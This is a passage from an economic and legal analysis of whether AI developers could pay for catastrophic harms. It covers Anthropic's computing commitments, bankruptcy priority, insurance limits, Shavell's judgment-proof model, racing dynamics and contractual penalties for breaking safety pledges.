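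Anthropic has promised most of its future income to suppliers of computing power. The October prospectus left the total blank, and outsiders' estimates differed. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) counted up to $807 billion in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. An amended filing in November put the total at $895.4 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that are not fixed commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

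Anthropic receives computing power in return for these commitments and can cancel some of them, so they differ from ordinary debts. For example, it can end one lease from SpaceX on 90 days' notice starting in 2027. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* mentions an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion in planned spending, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe even if it didn't use the computing power. If Anthropic failed, those suppliers would compete with accident victims for its remaining assets.

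### Why victims would collect less than the cash in hand

A company with $210 billion might be unable to pay a $125 billion claim by the time a court awards it, because the case could take years and the company would keep paying its bills in the meantime. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months of 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

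If Anthropic went bankrupt, its secured lenders would be repaid from the property pledged to them before other creditors got any of it. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* reports that Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks, which is secured until the company earns an investment-grade rating.

Victims also couldn't seize many of the chips Anthropic uses, because it doesn't own them. In one $63 billion deal, a company created for the purpose will borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips will secure that company's debt. An earlier deal raised $35 billion in a similar way.

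In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and some wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims. Accident victims normally belong to this group and have no priority over suppliers or bondholders. In June, Amazon held $6.2 billion of Anthropic notes that can convert into shares. Amazon would generally share with the victims if it still held the notes, but would rank behind them if it had converted the notes into shares.

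Suppose an accident leaves victims with $125 billion in claims and forces Anthropic to close with $210 billion still in the bank. Secured lenders take $15 billion, assuming the company had borrowed and spent its whole credit line, and bankruptcy costs and other priority claims take $5 billion, which leaves $190 billion for the victims and suppliers. The suppliers held $400 billion in contracts that Anthropic couldn't cancel, but they recover half by renting the capacity to others, so they claim $200 billion. With $325 billion in claims on $190 billion, each gets about 58 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $73 billion, although the company had far more cash than it owed them.

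If the accident killed a million people and the courts used the official value of $13.7 million per life, each family would get about $187,000. American courts don't set awards that way, and theirs would probably be lower. The federal fund for families of people killed on 11 September 2001 paid an average of about $2.1 million per death. If courts awarded that amount, each family would still get about $173,000. When claims exceed the available money by this much, the amount a court awards for each death makes little difference to what the family receives.

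The example assumes that Anthropic closes. A company that survived could pay victims out of future profits or by selling new shares. Anthropic's market value of around $1.18 trillion suggests that it could raise a lot, but that value mostly reflects profits that investors expect it to earn later. Even without an accident, the shares fell from $111.50 on their first day of trading, 19 November, to $81.90 at the close the following Tuesday. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, warned that a catastrophic safety incident "would be terrible for their stock", according to Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*.

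If a model caused a disaster, customers might abandon its developer and a government might ban the model. The developer's most valuable assets would then be model weights that nobody could sell and researchers who could leave. Lenders are wary even without a disaster. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* reports that bond fund managers expect the main agencies to rate Anthropic's debt below investment grade.

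Victims usually can't recover the shortfall from the company's owners. Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of Anthropic, but a shareholder normally risks only what it paid for its shares. The same rule protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, unless a court finds that the parent abused the legal separation between them or itself took part in the wrongdoing. A developer could therefore try to run its riskiest work through a subsidiary with little money.

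Courts sometimes resist such arrangements. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc products into a new subsidiary, which soon filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court threw out the filing in 2023 because the subsidiary could draw on the parent's money and so was not in financial distress. That reasoning would not help victims of a subsidiary whose parent had not promised to fund it.

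### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but Anthropic doubts there is enough of it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic also says it may be unable to buy coverage for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

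The warning alone is weak evidence, because a company has good reason to mention every possible danger in a prospectus. But the size of the insurance industry supports it. American property and casualty insurers held roughly $1.1 trillion in capital at the end of 2024, and that money also has to cover claims on every home, car and business they insure. The official value of a million lives is about 12 times that capital.

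Much smaller losses can be uninsurable if they all happen at once. An insurer can cover house fires because most houses don't burn in the same year. When thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one flaw can hurt them all. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. At $50 million each, those losses would total $500 billion, nearly half of the American insurers' capital.

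Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover some AI losses by default. Since 2025, insurers have been moving to exclude those losses. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business liability policy, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but the number of filings doesn't show how many policies contain one.

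Other insurers have started to sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Bloomberg Law warns that some of the new policies cover only a model the buyer has declared, and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

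National Law Review compares this with cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded the risk from ordinary policies and then built a separate market for it. The comparison is encouraging for everyday AI losses but less so for catastrophes. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude from standalone cyber policies any state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

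Insurers also seem to offer AI developers only small amounts of cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Making insurance compulsory could not by itself create insurers able to pay trillions.

Governments often pay when insurers can't. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments can't credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster. But with such relief, the victims' compensation no longer depends on the company's liability. When Congress created the September 11 fund, it also limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they carried. It could do the same for an AI developer that it considered too important to lose, even if the developer had broken a safety promise.

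### Losses that victims can't claim

Even a company with unlimited money would pay only for the losses that the law recognises. When someone dies, American wrongful-death laws mostly let certain relatives claim for the support and companionship they have lost. The award usually excludes the value of the person's own remaining life, and it may be very small if the person leaves no eligible relatives. In England and Wales, the parents of a young child killed by negligence can rarely claim much more than funeral costs and a fixed bereavement payment, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020.

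Courts are also reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost income without injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In 2015 a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover those losses in negligence.

An AI-driven attack on payment networks could do most of its damage by closing shops it never physically touched, and so could a pandemic. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid at $16 trillion and attributed nearly half of it to lost output.

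People who are not yet born have even weaker claims. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), a woman had taken the drug DES while pregnant. The drug allegedly damaged her daughter's reproductive system and caused her granddaughter to be born prematurely and disabled. New York's highest court refused to let the granddaughter sue, partly because it worried about unlimited liability, as it had when it rejected the warehouse owner's claim in *Moch*.

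Some harms are so widely shared that no individual could bring a tort suit over them. Weil gives the example of AI systems that interfere in an election or spread misinformation, though he doubts that these risks are large.

Statutory caps can also limit what victims recover for losses that the law does recognise. When an offshore oil rig exploded in 2010, federal law generally limited the liability of the operator, BP, to $75 million for damages other than clean-up costs, though BP eventually paid far more.

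### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP has put its total cost at more than $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties. It promised not to rely on the $75 million liability cap in federal law, which didn't protect grossly negligent companies anyway. The same law let fishermen and hotels claim lost profits even if the oil had not damaged anything they owned.

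Insurance contributed little because BP mostly insured itself, through a subsidiary that covered at most $700 million per accident. BP could pay the rest because it had earned about $17 billion the year before and owned oil fields, refineries and pipelines that kept their value after the spill. Its market value fell by about half within two months, but it sold about $38 billion in assets and spread a large part of its payments to governments over many years. Victims received as much as they did partly because the company survived.

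The Bhopal disaster in India killed far more people but cost the company far less. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant owned by an Indian company in which the American firm Union Carbide held 50.9%. The official death toll later passed 5,000, and campaigners put it several times higher.

India sued Union Carbide for more than $3 billion. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the American lawsuits to India, where courts usually awarded much less. Union Carbide argued that its Indian subsidiary was responsible for the plant. In 1989 it settled all the claims for $470 million, and its share price rose on the news. More than 570,000 people eventually received compensation, so the settlement came to about $820 per person.

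Union Carbide had about $10 billion in assets at the time of the leak, so lack of money doesn't explain the small settlement. The choice of court, the dispute over the subsidiary and the low value the law put on the victims' losses are better explanations. While the claims were pending, the company also came close to moving money out of the victims' reach by selling businesses and paying large sums to its shareholders to fight off a takeover. An Indian court then blocked further payouts until the company agreed to keep $3 billion in assets free of other claims.

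If an AI developer's model helped someone attack a poor country, the victims could face the same legal obstacles as the people of Bhopal. The developer would also have fewer assets that would keep their value after a disaster than BP had.

### When nobody can sue or collect

When a disaster is confined to one region, courts elsewhere in the country can still hear the claims. Hurricane Katrina closed the courts in New Orleans, but federal judges moved their work to other cities and Louisiana's governor suspended legal deadlines.

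Even when courts still work, they may be unable to make a defendant pay. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the Covid pandemic. China had refused to take part in the case and rejected the judgment, so Missouri has to look for Chinese assets that American law lets it seize. Weil sees a similar problem with foreign AI developers that hold few assets in the country where they cause harm. Treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments would help.

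Some catastrophes would leave nobody to pay compensation or receive it. Weil points out that no one could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe might still disrupt society enough to stop the legal system from working. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too, so a government guarantee wouldn't help. Insurance pools and public funds could increase the money available after a smaller disaster, and legislatures could let victims claim more of their losses. For extinction, a company can only be made to pay while the harm is still a risk.

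## How deterrence fails when the defendant cannot pay

When a company owes more in damages than it owns, its victims are not fully compensated. The company also has less reason to prevent the harm, because damages beyond its assets cost it nothing. In the simplest example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that would bring a $30,000 judgment, since either would take everything. Shavell had nuclear plants, oil spills and hotel fires in mind, but the reasoning applies to any company that could do more harm than it can pay for.

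### How much care a company takes

In Shavell's model, a company can make an accident less likely by taking care, for example by training its staff better or testing a product for longer. Let *x* be the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A company that can pay in full therefore bears this whole cost, and it keeps the cost lowest by taking the right amount of care. But if its assets *y* are smaller than the harm, it can lose only *y*. It then minimises

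*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

where min(*y*, *h*) means the smaller of the two. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the formula in this form.

A company spends more on care as long as each extra dollar cuts the damages it expects to pay by more than a dollar. If its assets are worth less than the harm, each cut in the probability of an accident saves it less money, so it stops adding care sooner. Its care keeps falling as its assets fall, and in the 1986 version a company with few enough assets takes none.

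In a hypothetical case, an AI company has promised safety measures that cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Keeping the pledge prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the cost. A company that could pay $1,000 billion in damages would keep it, because its own expected damages would also fall by $5 billion a year.

A company with $150 billion expects to pay $1.5 billion a year in damages if it breaks the pledge and $0.75 billion if it keeps it. It would be spending $2 billion to save $0.75 billion, so it breaks the pledge. To make keeping it worthwhile, the company's assets would have to satisfy

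0.5% × *y* ≥ $2 billion

which means at least $400 billion.

Deterrence does not improve when the public has more to lose. The table shows this for the same pledge and company across disasters of different sizes. The last row uses the estimated cost of Covid to the United States.

| Harm ($ billion) | Expected harm the pledge prevents each year ($ billion) | Expected damages it saves a company with $150 billion ($ billion) |
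|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 16,000 | 80 | 0.75 |

Once the harm passes $150 billion, the company's incentive to keep the pledge stops growing. In the last row, the company would still break the pledge even though the public would gain $40 for every dollar the company spent on keeping it.

It would not drop every precaution, though. A company with $150 billion gains from any measure that costs less than $1.5 billion for each percentage point of yearly risk it removes, whereas society would gain from paying up to $10 billion. The cheapest precautions therefore survive. Dividing the pledge into three parts shows which ones:

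| Measure | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Cut in yearly risk (percentage points) | Assets needed under strict liability ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 0.3 | 0.25 | 120 |
| Outside testing | 0.8 | 0.15 | 533 |
| Slower releases | 0.9 | 0.10 | 900 |

All three precautions are worth their cost to society. The company with $150 billion protects its weights and drops the other two. A company with $400 billion would keep the whole pledge if the choice were all or nothing, but it does better by protecting only its weights. A company keeps the whole pledge only if it has $900 billion. One that keeps only part of the pledge could truthfully cite the precautions it had taken while neglecting the most expensive ones.

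### Why negligence works with fewer assets

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If the courts accept the pledge as the measure of reasonable care, a company that keeps it spends $2 billion and owes nothing even if the disaster happens. A company that breaks it faces the full 1% chance of losing its assets. It keeps the pledge if

1% × *y* ≥ $2 billion

so $200 billion is enough, half of what strict liability requires.

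The outcomes differ because spending $2 billion to keep the pledge halves the company's expected damages under strict liability but eliminates them under negligence. Shavell shows that this holds generally. Under strict liability, a company gradually takes more care as its assets grow and, if it considers only average returns, reaches the right level only when its assets equal the harm. Under negligence, it jumps to the right level while its assets are still below the harm. A company too poor to make that jump takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

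Negligence also discourages partial compliance, because taking only some of the required care is no defence. A company must be able to pay about $227 billion to have an incentive to keep all three parts of the divided pledge under negligence, compared with $900 billion under strict liability.

These figures favor negligence because they assume that victims can always prove carelessness. If they can prove it only half the time, the assets needed double to $400 billion, and negligence loses its advantage over strict liability, which requires no such proof. Courts may also wrongly hold a company liable when it kept its pledge. If they do so after half of the accidents that happen despite its care, the assets needed rise from $200 billion to about $267 billion.

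The rules on causation could weaken deterrence even more. In Shavell's model, a careless company pays for every accident, including those that care would not have prevented, which here are half of the total. If courts could identify the preventable accidents and charged only for those, the company would again need $400 billion in assets for liability to make it keep its pledge. In practice, courts usually can't identify them, so they ask whether care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. For this pledge the chance is exactly 50%, so victims would lose every case, and liability would not make the company keep its pledge however large its assets were.

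In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate injurers who can't pay from injurers who escape liability altogether. Earlier writers had treated them as one group. More assets improve deterrence only for the first group. Under strict liability, even a company that could pay the entire $1,000 billion would break the pledge if victims had less than a 40% chance of winning.

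Shavell also assumes that care takes effort, not money. If a company pays for care in cash, victims have less to collect, so in effect they bear part of the cost. This discount on care can reverse the ranking of strict liability and negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence once care costs money, because a careful company under negligence owes no damages and so gets no discount.

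But the discount is tiny for rare disasters. A company that keeps the pledge has a 0.5% chance of losing everything, so its victims bear 0.5% of the $2 billion, or $10 million a year. That lowers the assets needed under strict liability from $400 billion to $398 billion. Shavell makes the same general point in his 2005 article, that this effect matters less when accidents are less likely.

### Too much risk, too little insurance

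A company also has to decide whether to carry on a dangerous activity. Suppose the model covered by the pledge earns $6 billion a year before safety costs, and that this is its whole value to society. Even if a company keeps the pledge, running the model costs $2 billion in precautions and $5 billion in expected harm, so society would be better off without it. But the company with $150 billion breaks the pledge, runs the model and still expects to be $4.5 billion ahead after damages.

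Negligence doesn't solve this problem, however rich the company is, because a company that keeps the pledge earns $4 billion after paying for its precautions and pays nothing for the remaining risk. Strict liability would make it give up the model only if it had at least $800 billion.

The better rule thus depends on what the company promised. Negligence suits a promise to take a specific precaution. It is less suited to a promise to pause, or not to release a model at all, because courts more often ask how carefully a company did something than whether it should have done it. Strict liability can influence the decision to go ahead without a court having to judge that decision, but it needs a much richer defendant than negligence does to be effective.

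Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for capping developers' liability, partly because he expects that a cap far above about $200 billion would only reduce their activity, without making them more careful. He does not support this judgment with a calculation. But in the example, a strictly liable company with $400 billion takes precautions that one with $200 billion does not. Less activity is also an improvement if a model does more expected harm than good.

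A company that can't pay for a disaster also has little reason to insure against one. If the company broke the pledge, full insurance for the $1,000 billion disaster, priced at its expected cost, would cost $10 billion a year. Without insurance, a company with $150 billion expects to pay only $1.5 billion a year. The other $8.5 billion of the premium would cover harm it could not have paid for anyway. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average returns buys no insurance. One that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above a certain level, so the companies most likely to leave victims unpaid are the least likely to insure.

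### Moving assets out of reach

So far we have treated the company's assets as fixed, but its owners can change them. A strictly liable company with $450 billion would keep the pledge, spending $2 billion a year on precautions and facing $2.25 billion a year in expected damages. If it first paid $300 billion to its shareholders, it could break the pledge and face expected damages of $1.5 billion a year. Its owners would be $2.75 billion a year better off, of which $2 billion would come from dropping the precautions.

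Paying out that much cash would cripple an AI developer, which needs the money for computing power. It could protect its assets with less harm to its business by leasing chips from a separate company or by borrowing from lenders who rank ahead of accident victims. Developers have ordinary financial reasons to do both, so neither shows an intention to avoid liability, but the effect on victims is the same whatever the motive.

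Borrowing affects deterrence less directly, because deterrence depends on how much the owners would lose, whoever receives it. If a disaster would cost them $100 billion, they have the same reason to prevent it whether the money goes to victims or to banks. Borrowing weakens deterrence when it lets the owners take money out of the company before the disaster or run it with less of their own money at risk.

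Some evidence suggests that companies organise themselves to avoid liability. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the incentive to evade liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large firm can leave its most dangerous work to a small one that would have little money to compensate workers who fell ill decades later.

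### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Disasters that cause $1 trillion in harm are too rare for researchers to compare how often rich and poor companies cause them. Researchers can instead study pollution, where accidents and leaks are common enough to count and legal changes have altered how much some companies stood to lose.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used administrative records from Texas oil and gas producers to study a 2001 law that required them to buy private cover for damages beyond their own assets. Before the law, some producers had been able to go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with the damage from their wells. According to the American Economic Association, sellers of the cover based premiums on a firm's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety history, so a careless firm with few assets paid more. Firms had to comply when they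 renewed their operating licences, and because renewals fell in different months, the timing helped Boomhower separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry.

Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and the firms produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production the small firms gave up. The rest ended, mainly at high-cost wells whose harm may have outweighed their value. The improved records and reduced production both fit Shavell's model, in which firms that can escape paying for harm take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.

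The Texas law did not end the problem. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in the state in a single year of the pandemic and left many wells abandoned. The state set the required bond by the number of wells. A company with 100 wells had to post only $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while plugging a well commonly costs tens of thousands. Even modest coverage changed how small firms behaved, but it fell far short of paying for the damage.

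A Supreme Court decision allowed a test in the opposite direction. Under the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, some appeals courts had made it fairly easy to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution, while others had not. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court overruled the stricter courts, which gave parents in their regions the protection that parents elsewhere already had. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared how emissions changed in the two groups (difference-in-differences).

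Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the model predicts, because a parent benefits less from protection when its subsidiary can pay its own debts. Akey and Appel found that these companies invested less in reducing pollution, which Shavell would call a drop in care, but found no evidence that they produced more, which he would call a rise in activity.

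An increase of 5% to 9% is real but modest. The effect was probably limited because the ruling removed only one source of liability, and other environmental laws still applied to the subsidiaries. The ruling also concerned whether a parent had to pay its subsidiary's debts, so many of the companies involved still had a lot to lose.

Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* (2024) reports a much larger difference, with each additional layer of corporate hierarchy associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than the other two, because there was no change in the law to help separate cause from effect. Companies may place plants that were already dirty lower in the hierarchy, in which case the extra layers don't increase total pollution. Even that would suggest that managers value the protection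 from liability.

These studies support the direction of the model's predictions but can't show how strongly a shortage of assets would affect an AI developer. Regulators can measure a plant's emissions every year, while a developer that neglects a 1% risk will probably look as safe as a careful one for decades. The leading developers also resemble the large Texas drillers more than the small ones when it comes to ordinary accidents, but even the richest developer could not fully pay for a harm of $1,000 billion.

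### What a trillion-dollar company has to lose

A leading AI developer can be worth several times the cash it holds. If a disaster ruined such a company, its owners would lose their expected future profits as well as the cash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this potential loss gives firms a "survival motive". The motive can make a firm more careful than Shavell's model predicts, and sometimes more careful than is best for society.

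This is a serious objection to the $150 billion calculation. If the company is worth $1,000 billion and a disaster would wipe out all of it, keeping the pledge saves the owners an expected $5 billion a year, so they will spend $2 billion to keep it.

But a catastrophe that drove away customers and staff could destroy much of that value even if nobody sued. Liability adds to the owners' loss only the value that would otherwise have survived. The table divides their expected loss into these two parts, assuming that claimants could collect everything that was left.

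| Value the disaster destroys without any lawsuit ($ billion) | Expected yearly saving from keeping the pledge, without liability ($ billion) | Most that liability can add ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 2 | 3 |
| 900 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the disaster alone would destroy at least $400 billion of the company's value, the company has enough reason to keep its pledge without liability. Liability can change its decision only if the disaster would destroy less than that. So the objection is right that a valuable company has much to lose, but in the worst disasters liability would account for little of the loss.

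A company's value could survive a disaster in several ways. If nobody traces the disaster to the company, it keeps its value, but nobody can sue it. If the government considers the company too important to lose, it may limit the company's liability, as Congress did for the airlines after 11 September. Liability would work best if the disaster mainly hurt outsiders and left the company's customers satisfied. Trout argues that markets discipline companies much better for harm to customers than for harm to outsiders, and BP's customers could go on buying its fuel after the Gulf of Mexico spill. It is doubtful that customers and governments would treat an AI developer the same way after a $1 trillion disaster.

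The owners also still can't lose more than the company's value, though that limit is higher than its cash. If a disaster would do $16,000 billion of harm, keeping the pledge would prevent $80 billion of expected harm a year, but it would save the owners of a $1,000 billion company at most $5 billion. They would refuse precautions that cost $6 billion, even though those precautions would be worth more than 13 times as much to the public.

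Much of the disagreement over whether AI developers are judgment-proof comes from imagining disasters of different sizes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, considers $20 billion roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. He concludes that the largest technology companies could easily pay that amount and that many startups could not. Friedman has pandemics in mind and concludes that no developer could pay. These conclusions are compatible because mainly small companies would be unable to pay $20 billion, while the whole industry would be unable to pay $1 trillion.

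### How a race adds to the problem

The survival motive can also make a company less careful. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that is more likely to fail from weak profits than from an accident spends even less on care than its limited assets alone would lead it to spend, because each dollar spent on safety makes failure from weak profits more likely.

A small competitive disadvantage can remove the owners' financial incentive to keep the pledge. Keeping the pledge saves the owners of the $1,000 billion company at most $5 billion a year and costs them $2 billion, a net gain of at most $3 billion. If the precautions also slow the company down and raise its yearly chance of losing the race and becoming worthless by 0.3 percentage points, the expected loss of $3 billion cancels that gain. Trout believes many AI startups are in roughly this situation, since they make large losses and depend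 on investors who expect rapid growth.

Friedman argues that the race and the shortage of assets make each other worse, because a company that spends computing power and money on safety falls behind faster rivals. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that others would build them anyway. On that view, a company that holds back loses market share without reducing the danger.

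When AI companies are racing, a company gains more by breaking its safety pledge, so it must have more assets to lose before liability can deter it. In the example, the gain is $2 billion if breaking the pledge only saves the cost of the precautions, and $5 billion if the company also takes $3 billion of profit from its rivals.

| Gain from breach ($ billion a year) | Assets needed under strict liability ($ billion) | Assets needed if keeping the pledge is a full defence ($ billion) |
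|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 | no amount is enough | 1,000 |

When a company would gain more than $5 billion by breaking its pledge, strict liability fails to deter it even if it could pay for the whole disaster, because damages can't exceed the harm. The pledge may still be worth keeping for society, since profit taken from a rival only moves money between companies. Without counting that transfer, the pledge costs $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm. Giving the company more assets would solve only the part of the problem that comes from its inability to pay.

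Trout considers the race a more important cause of neglected safety than the shortage of assets. He expects that Altman and Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that assets are unimportant. With $80 billion at stake, keeping the pledge would save a company only $0.4 billion a year in expected damages, so Shavell's model also predicts that the company would break a pledge that costs $2 billion a year. A test that could separate the two explanations would ask what Altman and Musk would do with $400 billion or more at stake.

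The combination is probably most dangerous in a company that has fallen behind. If the company has $10 billion and little future profit to protect, strict liability gives it a reason to spend only $50 million a year on the precautions in its pledge. It also has the most to gain from a risky shortcut, since it will probably fail anyway at its present pace. Suppose a leader with $400 billion and a laggard running the same risks make similar pledges. If both keep them, the chance that at least one company causes a disaster is about 1% a year, but it rises to about 1.5% if the laggard breaks its pledge.

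## Payments owed for the breach itself

A company that owes damages only after a disaster will probably never pay them, because the disaster will probably never happen. A payment for the breach itself is due when the company breaks its promise, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Take the pledge that costs $2 billion a year and halves a 1% yearly risk of disaster. If someone has an even chance of proving a breach, a payment *P* deters the company when

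50% × *P* ≥ $2 billion

so $4 billion is enough. If the company paid only for a breach that ended in disaster, it would need $400 billion at stake. That is a hundred times as much, because a company that breaks the pledge causes a disaster only about once in a hundred years.

A $4 billion payment for breaking the pledge deters the company equally well whether the disaster would cost $1,000 billion or kill everyone, and it falls due while courts are still open. A $20 billion payment would deter even a company that gained $10 billion a year from the breach, which strict liability could not do.

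The payment must grow with what the company gains from the breach, though. A company that hides its breach for five years saves $10 billion, so a single payment of $4 billion would not deter it. The contract would have to require $4 billion for each year of breach.

The company's assets still limit how much a payment can deter. If claimants could collect $150 billion and had a 50% chance of proving the breach, the company would expect to lose at most $75 billion. No payment written into the contract, however large, would deter a breach worth more than that to the company.

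With $150 billion at stake and even odds of proof, a company that breaks its promise faces an expected penalty of $75 billion. Few breaches are worth that much, but one that wins a race outright might be. In the earlier example of a head start that could end the race, a company with no penalty to fear gained by breaking its promise once its chance of a decisive win passed about 30%. The expected penalty raises that threshold to about 85%. A company certain of winning would still break its promise, because it would gain $95 billion before any penalty. Better monitoring could deter even that company if it raised the chance of proof above about 63%.

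### Where the money would come from

The parties can secure the payment in several ways. The table is based on the assumptions that $4 billion is at stake, that a bond costs 1% of its value a year, and that money in escrow earns six percentage points less than the company could earn with it.

| Instrument | Who holds the money or asset | Who receives it after a breach | Yearly cost to a company that keeps its promise |
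|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidated damages | The company | The other party to the contract | Almost nothing |
| Performance bond | A surety, usually an insurer | The beneficiary named in the bond | $40 million |
| Escrow | A bank or other neutral agent | The beneficiary named in the escrow agreement | $240 million |
| Forfeitable shares | A trustee | The beneficiary, as shares or as money from their sale | No cash |
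| Forfeitable licence | The company | Nobody, though rivals may gain customers | No cash |

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance, so the claimant avoids the expense of proving its loss. The claimant still has to sue and collect. If the company becomes insolvent before paying, the claimant shares what is left with other creditors. In a US liquidation, claims for penalties that don't compensate for an actual loss rank behind ordinary unsecured debts.

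Under a performance bond, the surety pays the beneficiary if the company breaks its promise, then recovers the money from the company. The surety therefore has a reason to check the company first, as the sellers of cover to Texas drillers did. Deterrence depends on the surety's right to recover the money, because without it the company could break a $2 billion promise and lose only the $40 million premium. Few sureties would want to risk $4 billion on such an unusual promise without collateral.

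Escrow solves the collection problem most directly, because the company has already handed over the money and can't pay it out to shareholders. But putting $150 billion in escrow would cost $9 billion a year in lost returns, more than the $5 billion of expected harm that the pledge prevents.

A company could pledge its future profits instead of its cash by issuing new shares to a trustee, who would cancel them if the company kept its promise and sell them if it didn't. At Anthropic's price of $81.90 in late November, about 49 million shares would be worth $4 billion. A fifth of the company would be worth about $236 billion, more than all its cash. But the shares would lose value if news of the breach frightened investors, and they might be worthless after a disaster. Executives could also pledge their own shares, so that the loss would fall on the people who decide whether to keep the promise.

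A licence could be a government permit, or a supplier's permission to use its chips or patents. Losing it could cost a company more than any fine, but would also hurt the hospitals and businesses that rely on the company's models. If the company expects this harm to deter the licensor from revoking the licence, it has little to fear. A threat to suspend permission for a single model would be milder and more believable.

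### The American rule against penalties

Courts don't always enforce the sum the parties agreed on. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, as the Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quotes it, permits only an amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty, and the claimant can recover only ordinary damages. New York similarly requires the sum to be reasonably proportionate to the probable loss, according to case law quoted in Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in New York*.

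A promise to prevent a catastrophe easily meets the requirement that the loss be hard to estimate. The amount is the greater problem, because courts compare the agreed sum with the loss, while deterrence depends on the company's gain and the chance of proving the breach. Suppose breaking the pledge saves a company $2 billion and wins it another $3 billion in profit that a rival would have earned. If the chance of proof is 50%, the payment must be at least $10 billion to deter the breach. If the company made the promise to the rival, a court would compare that $10 billion with a loss of $3 billion.

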